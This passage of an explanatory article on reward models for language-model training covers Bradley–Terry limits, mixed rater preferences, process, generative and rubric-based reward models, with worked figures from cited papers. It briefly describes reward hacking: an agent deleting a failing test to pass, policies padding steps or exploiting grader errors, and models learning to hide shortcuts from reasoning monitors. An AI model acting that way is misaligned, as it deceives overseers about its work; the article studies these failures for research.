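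The probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *RewardUQ* compares methods that give each score a range. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4, each plus or minus 0.5, the probability that a rater prefers the first could be from 0.45 to 0.86. More labels would narrow that range, but they wouldn't push the probability towards 1 if raters are divided.

### A wide gap can concern a small matter

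If two essays differ only in a few typos and 98 of 100 raters prefer the clean one, the score gap that fits their preferences is ln(98/2), or about 3.9. Suppose two answers about a medicine differ in the dose, which is right in one and dangerous in the other. If most raters can't spot the mistake and only 60 of 100 choose the right answer, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The reward for avoiding typos is then nearly ten times as large as the reward for avoiding the dangerous dose.

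The gap between two responses' scores measures how predictable the choice between them is. It reflects how much better one response is only if raters make more mistakes when two responses are closer in value. That assumption is plausible when one person judges one quality, such as which of two boxes is heavier, but it fails when the important difference is hard to see.

Some researchers estimate the strength of a preference from how long the rater takes to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model of decision-making in which a larger difference in reward makes choices quicker and more consistent. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to estimate strength, but cautions that converting them directly into score differences requires strong assumptions about the exact formula relating the two. Response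 times might help separate a firm preference from a guess, but they wouldn't solve the problem in the medicine example. Raters notice a typo at once but may need minutes to check a dose, so the typo would look even more important.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares about the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority can't plan for university without that information.

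Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing a piece of information in a response, and 20% gain 20 points. Including it adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points of value on average. But four users in five choose the response that leaves it out, so the fitted score is 1.4 higher without it. If the minority gained only 2 points, including the information would lose 0.4 points on average, yet the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by their average value from comparisons like these, however many comparisons it has.

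If every user rated responses on a common scale, fitting a score to the ratings by least squares would recover the average value. But people don't share a scale, which is what led researchers to use comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences is sometimes an advantage, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

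### Preferences that no set of scores can fit

Three responses to a prompt differ in accuracy, warmth and brevity. Raters fall into three groups of equal size, and each group ranks the responses by the quality it cares about:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

The majority's preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. For example, two-thirds of raters might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. Scores can't represent such a cycle, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C.

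Suppose raters never compare A with C. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so the fitted odds for A over C are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, but the true share who prefer A to C is one-third. This error is undetectable from the data because the scores match both observed pairs exactly, and they would match new labels on those pairs just as well.

If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the evidence cancels out and all three scores are equal. Comparing some pairs more often than others changes the scores. In the table, B's score is fixed at 0, and the only thing that varies is how often raters compare A with C, relative to each of the other two pairs.

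| A compared with C | Score of A | Score of C | Predicted share preferring A to C | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Half as often | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Three times as often | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The raters and their opinions are the same in every row. Response A ranks best in the first row and worst in the last only because the developer sent different pairs for labelling.

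### What the fit recovers when Bradley–Terry is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general rule. With unlimited labels, training finds the scores that minimise

Σ *n<sub>ij</sub>* × KL(*p<sub>ij</sub>* ‖ σ(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*)),

where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is how often raters compare responses *i* and *j*, *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the true share who prefer *i*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted shares. Each term is zero when the prediction is exact. If no scores can make every term zero, training settles for the closest fit, and pairs that appear more often count for more.

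The researchers checked this on two artificial sets of preferences. One followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other didn't but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to about 131,000, the scores approached the same target for both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. More comparisons bring the scores closer to the best Bradley–Terry approximation but can't reduce the error in that approximation.

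They also identify a case where Bradley–Terry fits exactly, which is when the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. The score is then

*r*(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*<sub>+</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>−</sub>(*y* | *x*)],

where *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub> are the probabilities of response *y* among the preferred and the rejected responses. A response that is three times as common among the preferred ones scores ln 3, or 1.1.

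This formula helps explain why Melikidze and colleagues got a poor reward model when they always preferred a large Qwen model's response to a small one's. In that dataset, the ideal score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the large model is than the small one to write the text. This score fits the labels perfectly, but it measures which model wrote the response. If dataset builders instead create each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are far from independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may not suit such data.

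The choice of comparisons matters for real data too. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the results show agreement with that model rather than with people. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself agreed with the labels 82.2% of the time. Training on the SHP dataset gave 78.4%, while HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which the researchers describe as emphasising safety, gave 74.0% and 74.8%. The two safety datasets had wider score gaps than SHP, but by the researchers' measure, their comparisons contained much less information about the differences being tested.

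### How the fit combines different raters

A reward model's input normally includes the prompt and the responses, but not who labelled them or which standard that person applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that when raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. In their version, a response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to each of the other responses.

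At the best fit, the loss's upward and downward pushes on each score cancel, so a response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A higher score raises the predicted chance of winning against every opponent, so the response with the higher score must also have the higher average win rate. In the circular example, each response beats one opponent two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, so all three average one-half and tie.

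The Borda count can rank a response above one that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to each of the others by 60% of raters, so its average is 60%. B is preferred to A by 40% and to C by everyone, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest score. The fitted scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

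A would have scored higher without C in the pool. The order of two responses can therefore depend on a third that nobody considers the best. For a language model, the pool is whatever responses the developer happened to sample, so adding a weak model's responses could change which of two good answers scores higher.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% group pretends to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might have one if a company trains on their votes.

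Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted order does match average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Variation from tired raters and small differences in taste might come close to this. The Pell Grant case does not meet the condition because one response matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to the rest.

### Replacing the single score

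**Score distributions.** Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a distribution of values for each response, as the ordinal model described earlier does. Their simpler version gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The predicted chance that response *a* beats response *b* is

Φ((μ<sub>*a*</sub> − μ<sub>*b*</sub>) / √(*s<sub>a</sub>*² + *s<sub>b</sub>*²)),

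where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed values.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers then used the models to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher. The table gives the results for a standard single score and for the second version of the method.

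| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution did worse than a single score until the researchers judged each response by a value near the bottom of its range. A helpful but harmful answer has a wide range, because half of the labels favoured that kind of answer and half opposed it, so this cautious method lowers its score sharply. The distributions also showed that the labels mixed two standards. In the bell-curve version, the responses explained 53% of the variation in value for the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% for the two halves. The experiment tested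 how reward models rank existing responses, and training a policy on the cautious scores might expose other weaknesses.

A distribution can represent some circular preferences. Suppose a model that outputs ratings from 1 to 9, like the ordinal model, gives A an equal chance of a 2, 4 or 9, B an equal chance of a 1, 6 or 8, and C an equal chance of a 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Independent ratings can't reach two-thirds in all three comparisons; the limit is about 62%. All three averages are 5, so a developer who uses the average rating as the reward gets the same three-way tie as before. The bell-curve version can't represent circular preferences, because the response with the higher mean is always more likely to win.

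Another reply is to learn several reward functions. Thies and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues that trains a set of reward functions so that the share scoring one response above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the circular example, one function per group would reproduce every majority exactly, and no function would have to rank the responses in a circle.

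The potential gain depends on how much raters differ. In the InstructGPT project, reward models were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of raters outside their training data than those of raters within it, which leaves little room for improvement in that small pool. Disagreement was much more common in MultiPref. In HH-RLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness labels were recorded separately, the model trained on harmlessness labels almost never scored the harmful response higher, and the model trained on helpfulness labels predicted helpfulness judgments most accurately.

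If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it can use that group's scores. The chatbot for students could mention the Pell Grant to those who need it. A policy that must give everyone the same answer still needs a rule for combining the scores. Lambert cites Arrow's theorem in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, which shows that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable fairness conditions. Separate models at least make the rule explicit, whereas the standard loss applies the Borda count without anyone choosing it.

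A model can also take two responses together as input and output the probability that the first is preferred, without scoring either one. Such a model can represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, so game-based methods use the probability that the response is preferred to an opponent's. The opponent is usually another policy or a copy of the same one. Training aims for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time.

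In the circular example, a policy that always writes A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes C. The solution is to write each response a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. In the 60–40 example, the solution is to always write A, which most raters prefer to either alternative, rather than B, the Borda winner. The game counts only how many people prefer each response, so it would leave out the Pell Grant too.

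Reading both responses together brings no clear advantage on ordinary benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists DeepSeek's results for a pairwise model and a Bradley–Terry model, each with 27 billion parameters. The pairwise model scored higher on RewardBench, 87.1 to 81.7, but was almost level on a second benchmark and about two points lower on the other two. Without RewardBench, which has known data contamination problems, the pairwise model averaged 62.9 and the Bradley–Terry model 64.3. These benchmarks count whether a model picks the designated winner of each pair, so they can't show whether the pairwise model represents divided or circular preferences better. The pairwise model also takes more computing, since fully ranking 16 responses requires 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores.

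### Where a correct order is enough

Many uses of a reward model don't require its scores to measure value. A developer choosing the best of 16 answers to one prompt only needs the best answer to score highest, and any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves the choice the same. Moderate errors are harmless too. Pukdee and colleagues note that two responses stay in the right order as long as the error in the estimated gap between their scores is smaller than the true gap. If the true gap is 1, any estimate between 0 and 2 keeps them in the right order.

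Mistakes therefore happen mostly in near-ties, where the wrong choice usually does little harm. The medicine example is an exception, since the gap there is small only because few raters noticed the danger. The defence also works only if a correct order exists. The circular example with three groups has no correct order, and in the 60–40 example the developer must first decide whether "correct" means the majority's choice or the highest average.

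Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either response in each of the earlier pairs. With the penalty's strength β set to 1, the best policy avoids the typos 98% of the time but gives the right dose only 60% of the time, matching the shares of raters who chose those responses. With β at 0.1, it gives the right dose 98% of the time. A weak penalty makes the order matter more than the size of the gap, but it also makes the policy favor the worse response more strongly in any pair that the reward model has in the wrong order.

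## Scoring steps, long runs and written judgements

A preference score covers a whole response, so it doesn't show which part was good or bad. The reward model also has to produce the score without first reasoning in writing. Developers use several other kinds of reward that avoid one or both of these limits.

| Type | Label | Output | How it becomes one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Whether the final answer is correct | A probability at every token | The probability at the last token |
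| Process reward model | Whether each step is correct | A probability after every step | The product or the minimum |
| Generative reward model | Which response a rater preferred | A written assessment and a verdict | The probability of "Yes", or the share of comparisons won |
| Rubric | Whether the response meets each item | A list of passes and fails | A weighted sum |

### Outcome reward models

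An outcome reward model reads a problem and a solution and predicts, after every token, whether the final answer will be correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built the first ones at OpenAI and called them verifiers (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). The team collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, each taking two to eight steps to solve, and had a language model write 100 solutions to every training problem. A program then labelled each solution correct or incorrect by checking only its final answer.

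For a solution of *T* tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ [*c* ln *p<sub>t</sub>* + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*)],

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted probability at token *t*. If the model predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at three tokens of a correct solution, the average loss is 0.39. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the same predictions give a loss of 1.40. Each solution has its own label, so no pairs are needed. As Lambert points out, some papers also use the name for a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, but that is still an ordinary preference model.

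Every token in a solution gets the same label, including the tokens before a mistake. But many solutions start in similar ways, and the loss is lowest when the prediction at a token equals the share of those solutions that end correctly. An early prediction therefore estimates how likely the writing model is to reach a correct ending from that point. It resembles the quantity *V* from the discussion of regret, except that it is based on the writing model's usual continuations instead of the best possible one.

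Cobbe and colleagues also trained a version that predicted only once, at the end. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the version that predicted at every token overtook it. They suspect that the extra predictions push the model to follow the reasoning instead of memorising answers. Using the verifier to choose the best of 100 solutions helped about as much as making the writing model 30 times larger. Even verifiers much smaller than the writing model worked well, so the researchers suggest that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse cues.

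The labels mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, so an outcome reward model learns to score such solutions highly.

### Grading each step

A process reward model grades each step of the reasoning. The best-known one comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions one step per line, and raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be valid but a poor suggestion. The raters knew the final answer but didn't see a reference solution, and they stopped at the first negative step.

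The researchers collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed raters solutions that the current reward model scored highly despite their wrong answers, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Although only 14% of the labelled solutions were correct, 73% of the steps were. In a later simulation, choosing solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as many labels as this method.

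The model outputs a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that step *i* is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. With *c<sub>i</sub>* as the label for the step, and neutral steps counted as either correct or incorrect, Lambert writes the loss as

loss = −Σ [*c<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *c<sub>i</sub>*) ln(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)].

Consider a solution whose three steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. There are two common ways to turn these into one number:

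- **Minimum:** the solution scores 0.30, the same as its weakest step.
- **Product:** the solution scores 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.26, the probability that every step is correct.

An average would give 0.72, which hides the likely mistake. The product lowers the score of long solutions even when every step looks correct. Twenty steps at 0.97 each have a product of 0.54 but a minimum of 0.97. Choosing between the product and the minimum made little difference in practice. When Lightman and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem, the selected solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as wrong, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

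The same probabilities show where the solution probably went wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the label as the position of the first wrong step, because it can be unclear what counts as correct after that. In the example, the chance that the first mistake is in step 1 is 0.05. For step 2 it is 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.10, and for step 3 it is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.60. The remaining 0.26 is the chance of no mistake. If a rater marks step 3 as the first mistake, the loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51.

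On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't even. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, using their large process reward model in place of raters. All the small reward models learned from the same solutions, and only the labels differed.

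Step labels did best at every dataset size, followed by outcome labels from the large model and then labels from checking the final answer. The large model's outcome labels were better than answer checking because the model rejected solutions with wrong reasoning. The advantage of step labels over those outcome labels must come from showing where the mistake is, since both give the same information about a correct solution. This is especially valuable on hard problems, where nearly every attempt contains an error and learning only that a solution is wrong gives little information.

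Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that step and outcome labels led to similar accuracy on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains why their results differ from these, because their curves show a few step labels doing about as well as many outcome labels. They didn't train the solution-writing model on the scores, so their results show that step scores are good for choosing between finished solutions but don't show whether the scores are good rewards.

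### Step labels without raters

Step labels from people are expensive, so most later work generates them automatically. The usual method, from a system called Math-Shepherd, samples several continuations from the end of a step and labels the step with the fraction that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step 2 but only 1 of 8 after step 3, the labels are 0.75 and 0.125. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a variant that labels step 3 with the change, here −0.625. This is an advantage in the sense used for clips, again measured against the sampling model's usual behaviour.

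*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates labels that record whether a step is correct, as a rater's do, from labels like these, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. A correct step can get a low label if it leads into a calculation that the sampling model usually gets wrong. A wrong step can get a high label if the model tends to fix the mistake later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct this second error, and reports that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the continuations. A stronger model would recover from more mistakes, so the same wrong step would get a higher label.

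*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labels from sampled continuations produced worse process reward models than labels from a judge model or from people. The researchers then kept only the solutions on which the sampled continuations and the judge agreed about where the error was, about 40% of the original 860,000. A model trained on this smaller set was much better at finding the wrong step than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as good as one trained on the judge's labels. The three models were almost equally good at picking the best solution, so a process reward model can be good at choosing solutions without being good at locating mistakes.

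Researchers have since tried several ways to make labels easier to produce or more accurate. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* avoids repeated sampling and reports that its labels train better process reward models than sampled labels do. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label steps, then trains a model that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. Lean doesn't have a judge model's biases, but a label is useful only if the formal version means the same as the original sentence.

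*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that doesn't use step labels. PRIME derives step rewards from a model trained only on outcomes and keeps updating that model on the policy's latest solutions. The review says that automatic labels can still be worse than labels from judges or people, so the problem remains open even in mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check.

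### Step scores as a reward

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a policy can raise its total by padding a solution with extra steps, a problem that doesn't arise when choosing between finished solutions. The three step scores above add up to 2.15. Adding three trivial but correct steps at 0.95 each raises the total to 5.0 without fixing the mistake. Giving the product or the minimum of the step scores as a single reward at the end avoids this, but that reward doesn't identify which step to change. A compromise is to reward each step by the change in the estimated chance of success. These changes add up to the final chance minus the starting one, so padding gains nothing as long as the estimates are accurate.

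*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic errors in the process reward model without reasoning any better, and advises against using step scores as the main reward.

Correct steps also don't guarantee good reasoning, since a model can take dozens of valid but pointless ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, therefore went back to comparisons. They collected pairs of reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its final response), keeping only those that led to a correct answer. A judge model compared each pair for efficiency and effectiveness, both in overall structure and in individual steps, then combined the four verdicts into one preference. The researchers fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to 103,000 of these pairs.

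The paper reports improvements of up to 19.3% from choosing between traces by this score, and up to 3.9% from adding the score to the reward in reinforcement learning. Both traces in every training pair were correct, so the score must measure something besides whether the answer is correct, and the developer can combine it with a check on the answer.

Rewarding the reasoning may make it less useful for monitoring the model. If a grader marks down reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the policy may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) lists as a benefit that step rewards directly train a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, meaning the model's written reasoning, during reinforcement learning. This removes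 the direct pressure on the reasoning. Training still changes the reasoning indirectly, because a reward for the final answer normally makes all the tokens that led to it more likely.

### Runs of software agents

A software agent works on a task through many actions, such as opening files, searching the web or clicking buttons, and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The developer has to decide what the grader sees:

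- **Only the final state.** A program runs the tests and returns 1 or 0. This is cheap and consistent, but an agent that deletes the failing test also gets 1.
- **The whole run.** A judge model could notice the deletion, but it may have to find one line in tens of thousands of tokens.
- **One action at a time, with what came before it.** This gives the algorithm more detail, but opening a particular file can look sensible and turn out to be useless.

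A grader can also read a shortened version. Zhang, Li and colleagues had a language model work out which earlier steps each step in their long reasoning traces depends on. The judge assessed the overall structure from a short summary of each part, and the individual steps from the full text of only the main path to the answer. The same approach could work for an agent's run, though a summary might leave out the deleted test.

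When a run gets a single reward, the simplest way to divide credit is to give every action an equal share. Suppose four runs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Group-relative normalisation turns these into 1.73 for the first run and −0.58 for each of the others, and every action gets its run's number. The useless actions in the successful run become more likely along with the useful ones, as happens with the tokens of a single response.

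Grading an agent's individual actions is harder than grading steps in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its worth from how the run turns out. They could restart the run after each action and let the agent finish several times. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed when started just before an action and 4 of 8 succeed when started just after it, the action scores 0.25. But making eight attempts after each of 40 actions would take 320 extra attempts to grade one run, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

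Checks written as code use far fewer resources. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, every basic operation has a declared input type and output type, and a program checks that each step matches them. No model has to learn this check, so there is no learned grader to exploit. The check catches an operation that returns text where it should return a list of dates, but not one that returns the wrong dates.

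Agents that look things up need two judgements per step, because a conclusion can follow logically from a claim that no source supports. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model to check both whether the reasoning is valid and whether the retrieved passages support it. The model writes a short rationale before it labels each step. Its scores guide a search over possible next steps, and the results are turned into preference pairs for training the policy.

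Lambert lists two 2025 benchmarks for reward models that grade agents. Agent-RewardBench covers perception, planning and safety in agents that work with images and text, and CUARewardBench covers agents that operate a computer. Both test whether a reward model judges existing runs correctly. An agent trained on the reward model's scores will produce new kinds of runs, which these tests can't cover in advance.

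### Generative reward models

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. Developers train it to judge, whereas a judge model that labels data can do this from a prompt alone. The two main designs are *pairwise* models, which read two responses and pick the better one, and *pointwise* models, which read one response and grade it.

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, use a pointwise model that reads the prompt and a response, then writes out reasoning about the response's quality. The system then adds the question "Is this response good?" and uses the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the score. Because the model doesn't have to generate the verdict, it can't give one in the wrong format.

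To turn pairwise verdicts into rewards for four responses to a prompt, the developer can compare each response with the other three and use its share of wins as the reward. A response that wins two of its three comparisons scores 0.67.

The training data is the same as for an ordinary reward model. Its labels don't include written assessments, so developers have to teach the model to write them another way. Early methods trained it to imitate assessments from a stronger model. More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an assessment and a verdict, then receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

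This reward is easy to earn by luck, since a guess is right half the time. The earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which found that many correct verdicts rest on flawed critiques, also tested a remedy on the HelpSteer3 data, where raters explained their choices. A language model extracts the main points from the rater's explanation and from the reward model's critique, then measures how well they match. The measure, called F1, combines the share of the critique's points that are in the rater's explanation with the share of the rater's points that are in the critique. If the rater makes three points, the critique makes four, and two are the same, the shares are 0.50 and 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. The reward is then

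- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or lower,
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5,

where λ is a bonus between 0 and 1. Counting only the share of the rater's points that appear in the critique tended to cause reward hacking, perhaps because a critique can raise that share by listing every possible fault. With F1, two models based on DeepSeek-R1 did better than with the verdict reward alone. Most datasets have no written explanations, so the researchers also trained a second reward model to predict this reward for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the critiques changed.

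### A Bradley–Terry loss for written assessments

Feng and colleagues kept the preference labels but changed the loss. Their model writes several assessments of each response, and each assessment leads to its own probability of "Yes". They average these probabilities and treat the averages as the strengths in the original Bradley–Terry formula:

*P*(preferred wins) = *q*<sub>preferred</sub> / (*q*<sub>preferred</sub> + *q*<sub>rejected</sub>),

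where *q* is the average probability of "Yes" for a response. Suppose two assessments of the preferred response lead to 0.8 and 0.6, and two assessments of the rejected one lead to 0.5 and 0.2. The averages are 0.70 and 0.35, so *P* is 0.67 and the loss is −ln 0.67 = 0.41.

A training step changes the verdicts and the assessments together. It makes both assessments of the preferred response more likely, pushing the one that led to 0.8 more than the one that led to 0.6. It makes both assessments of the rejected response less likely, especially the one that led to 0.5. As in the standard loss, each push is multiplied by 1 − *P*, so pairs that the model already gets right have little effect.

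A reward for a matching verdict lacks this last factor. The table shows how much the factor matters for a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, measured by the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Helpful and harmless | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar, reading an assessment written before training | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
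| Generative, full loss | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| Generative, without the factor 1 − *P* | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

A scalar model is an ordinary reward model that outputs a single number. Giving it a ready-made assessment to read hardly helped, so most of the gain must come from learning to write useful assessments.

### How they compare with scalar models

Newer results comparing generative and scalar reward models on reward-model tests depend on the task and on how developers train the model. Lambert says that generative models tend to score lower, which was a fair summary of earlier work.

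The clearest gains are in mathematics, where writing lets the model check the working. *Generative Verifiers* (2025) trained a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters to write out its checks. Using it to choose between solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. In one example, the generative model caught a solution's failure to account for the word "each" in the question, an error the scalar model missed.

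The generative model's advantage is much smaller on general preferences. It leads by 1.3 points on helpfulness and harmlessness in the table above, a small gap for a test of 1,000 pairs. Feng and colleagues also found that generative models trained only to match the label did worse than scalar ones. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained this way ranked 64.7% of the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and 53.7% of the mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 70.4% and 85.4% when trained with their own method. RM-R1, a published generative model built on the same Qwen model, scored 62.7% and 55.0%, and further training on Feng and colleagues' data barely changed these scores.

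Wang and colleagues, by contrast, describe generative models as more accurate and robust than scalar ones. The two papers use different test sets, which may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues also tested each model with a single assessment per response and gave their own generative models no worked examples to start from. Other developers often use such examples and take a vote over several verdicts. The models Feng and colleagues trained had at most 8 billion parameters, so the ranking could change with larger ones.

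Writing assessments takes much more compute than producing scores alone. For 16 responses to one prompt, a scalar model reads each response once and generates no text. If each assessment runs to 1,000 tokens, the limit Feng and colleagues set, a pointwise model generates up to 16,000 tokens. A pairwise model that compares every pair in both orders writes 240 assessments, or up to 240,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning repeats this for thousands of prompts, so a developer might prefer a scalar model even if it is slightly less accurate.

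Scalar models are also more consistent than generative ones. They give the same text the same score every time, and they can't prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. A generative model might assess a response favourably on one attempt and critically on the next. Lambert mentions a common remedy, having the model always pick its most likely next token. This makes the verdict repeatable, but it can still be wrong. Averaging several assessments reduces the variation but takes several times as much computation.

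### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgement into items that a grader can check separately. The grader is usually a judge model, though a program can check items such as a word limit. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the response meets item *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the item's weight, the score is

score = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for naming the main drug interaction and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. A response that gives only the correct dose scores 0.5, and so does one that gets the dose wrong but meets the other two items. If the two should not score the same, the developer can make the dose a condition, so that any response with the wrong dose scores 0.

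Rubrics suit tasks with many explicit requirements. Feng and colleagues cite AdvancedIF, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues that uses rubrics both to test how well models follow instructions and to train them. Rubrics also make low scores easy to explain, because the developer can see which items an answer failed. But the policy gets no credit for anything the rubric leaves out. For example, an answer can meet all three items about the medicine and still be so badly written that a patient misreads it.

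Someone has to choose the weights, and preference labels can help. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the score gap before dividing by the total weight is

gap = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*(*c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>A</sup> − *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>B</sup>).

Putting this weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry loss fits the weights to raters' choices. If the fitted weights are 2.0 for the dose and 0.8 for the interaction, the model predicts that 77% of raters will prefer a response that meets only the dose item to one that meets only the interaction item. Fitting a few weights should take far fewer comparisons than training a whole network. The weights still reflect what raters noticed, so if many raters miss a wrong dose, the developer would do better to set that weight by hand.

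## Where learned scores fail and how this is measured

The usual test of a reward model is to keep some comparisons out of its training data and count how often the model scores the preferred response higher. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't reach 100% on this test, because raters sometimes choose the worse response.

Suppose each label is right 84% of the time, the figure worked out earlier from InstructGPT's agreement rate. If a reward model picks the better response with probability *a*, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters', its held-out accuracy will be

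0.84*a* + 0.16(1 − *a*).

A perfect model would therefore score 84%, and a model that scores 72% would really be right about 82% of the time.

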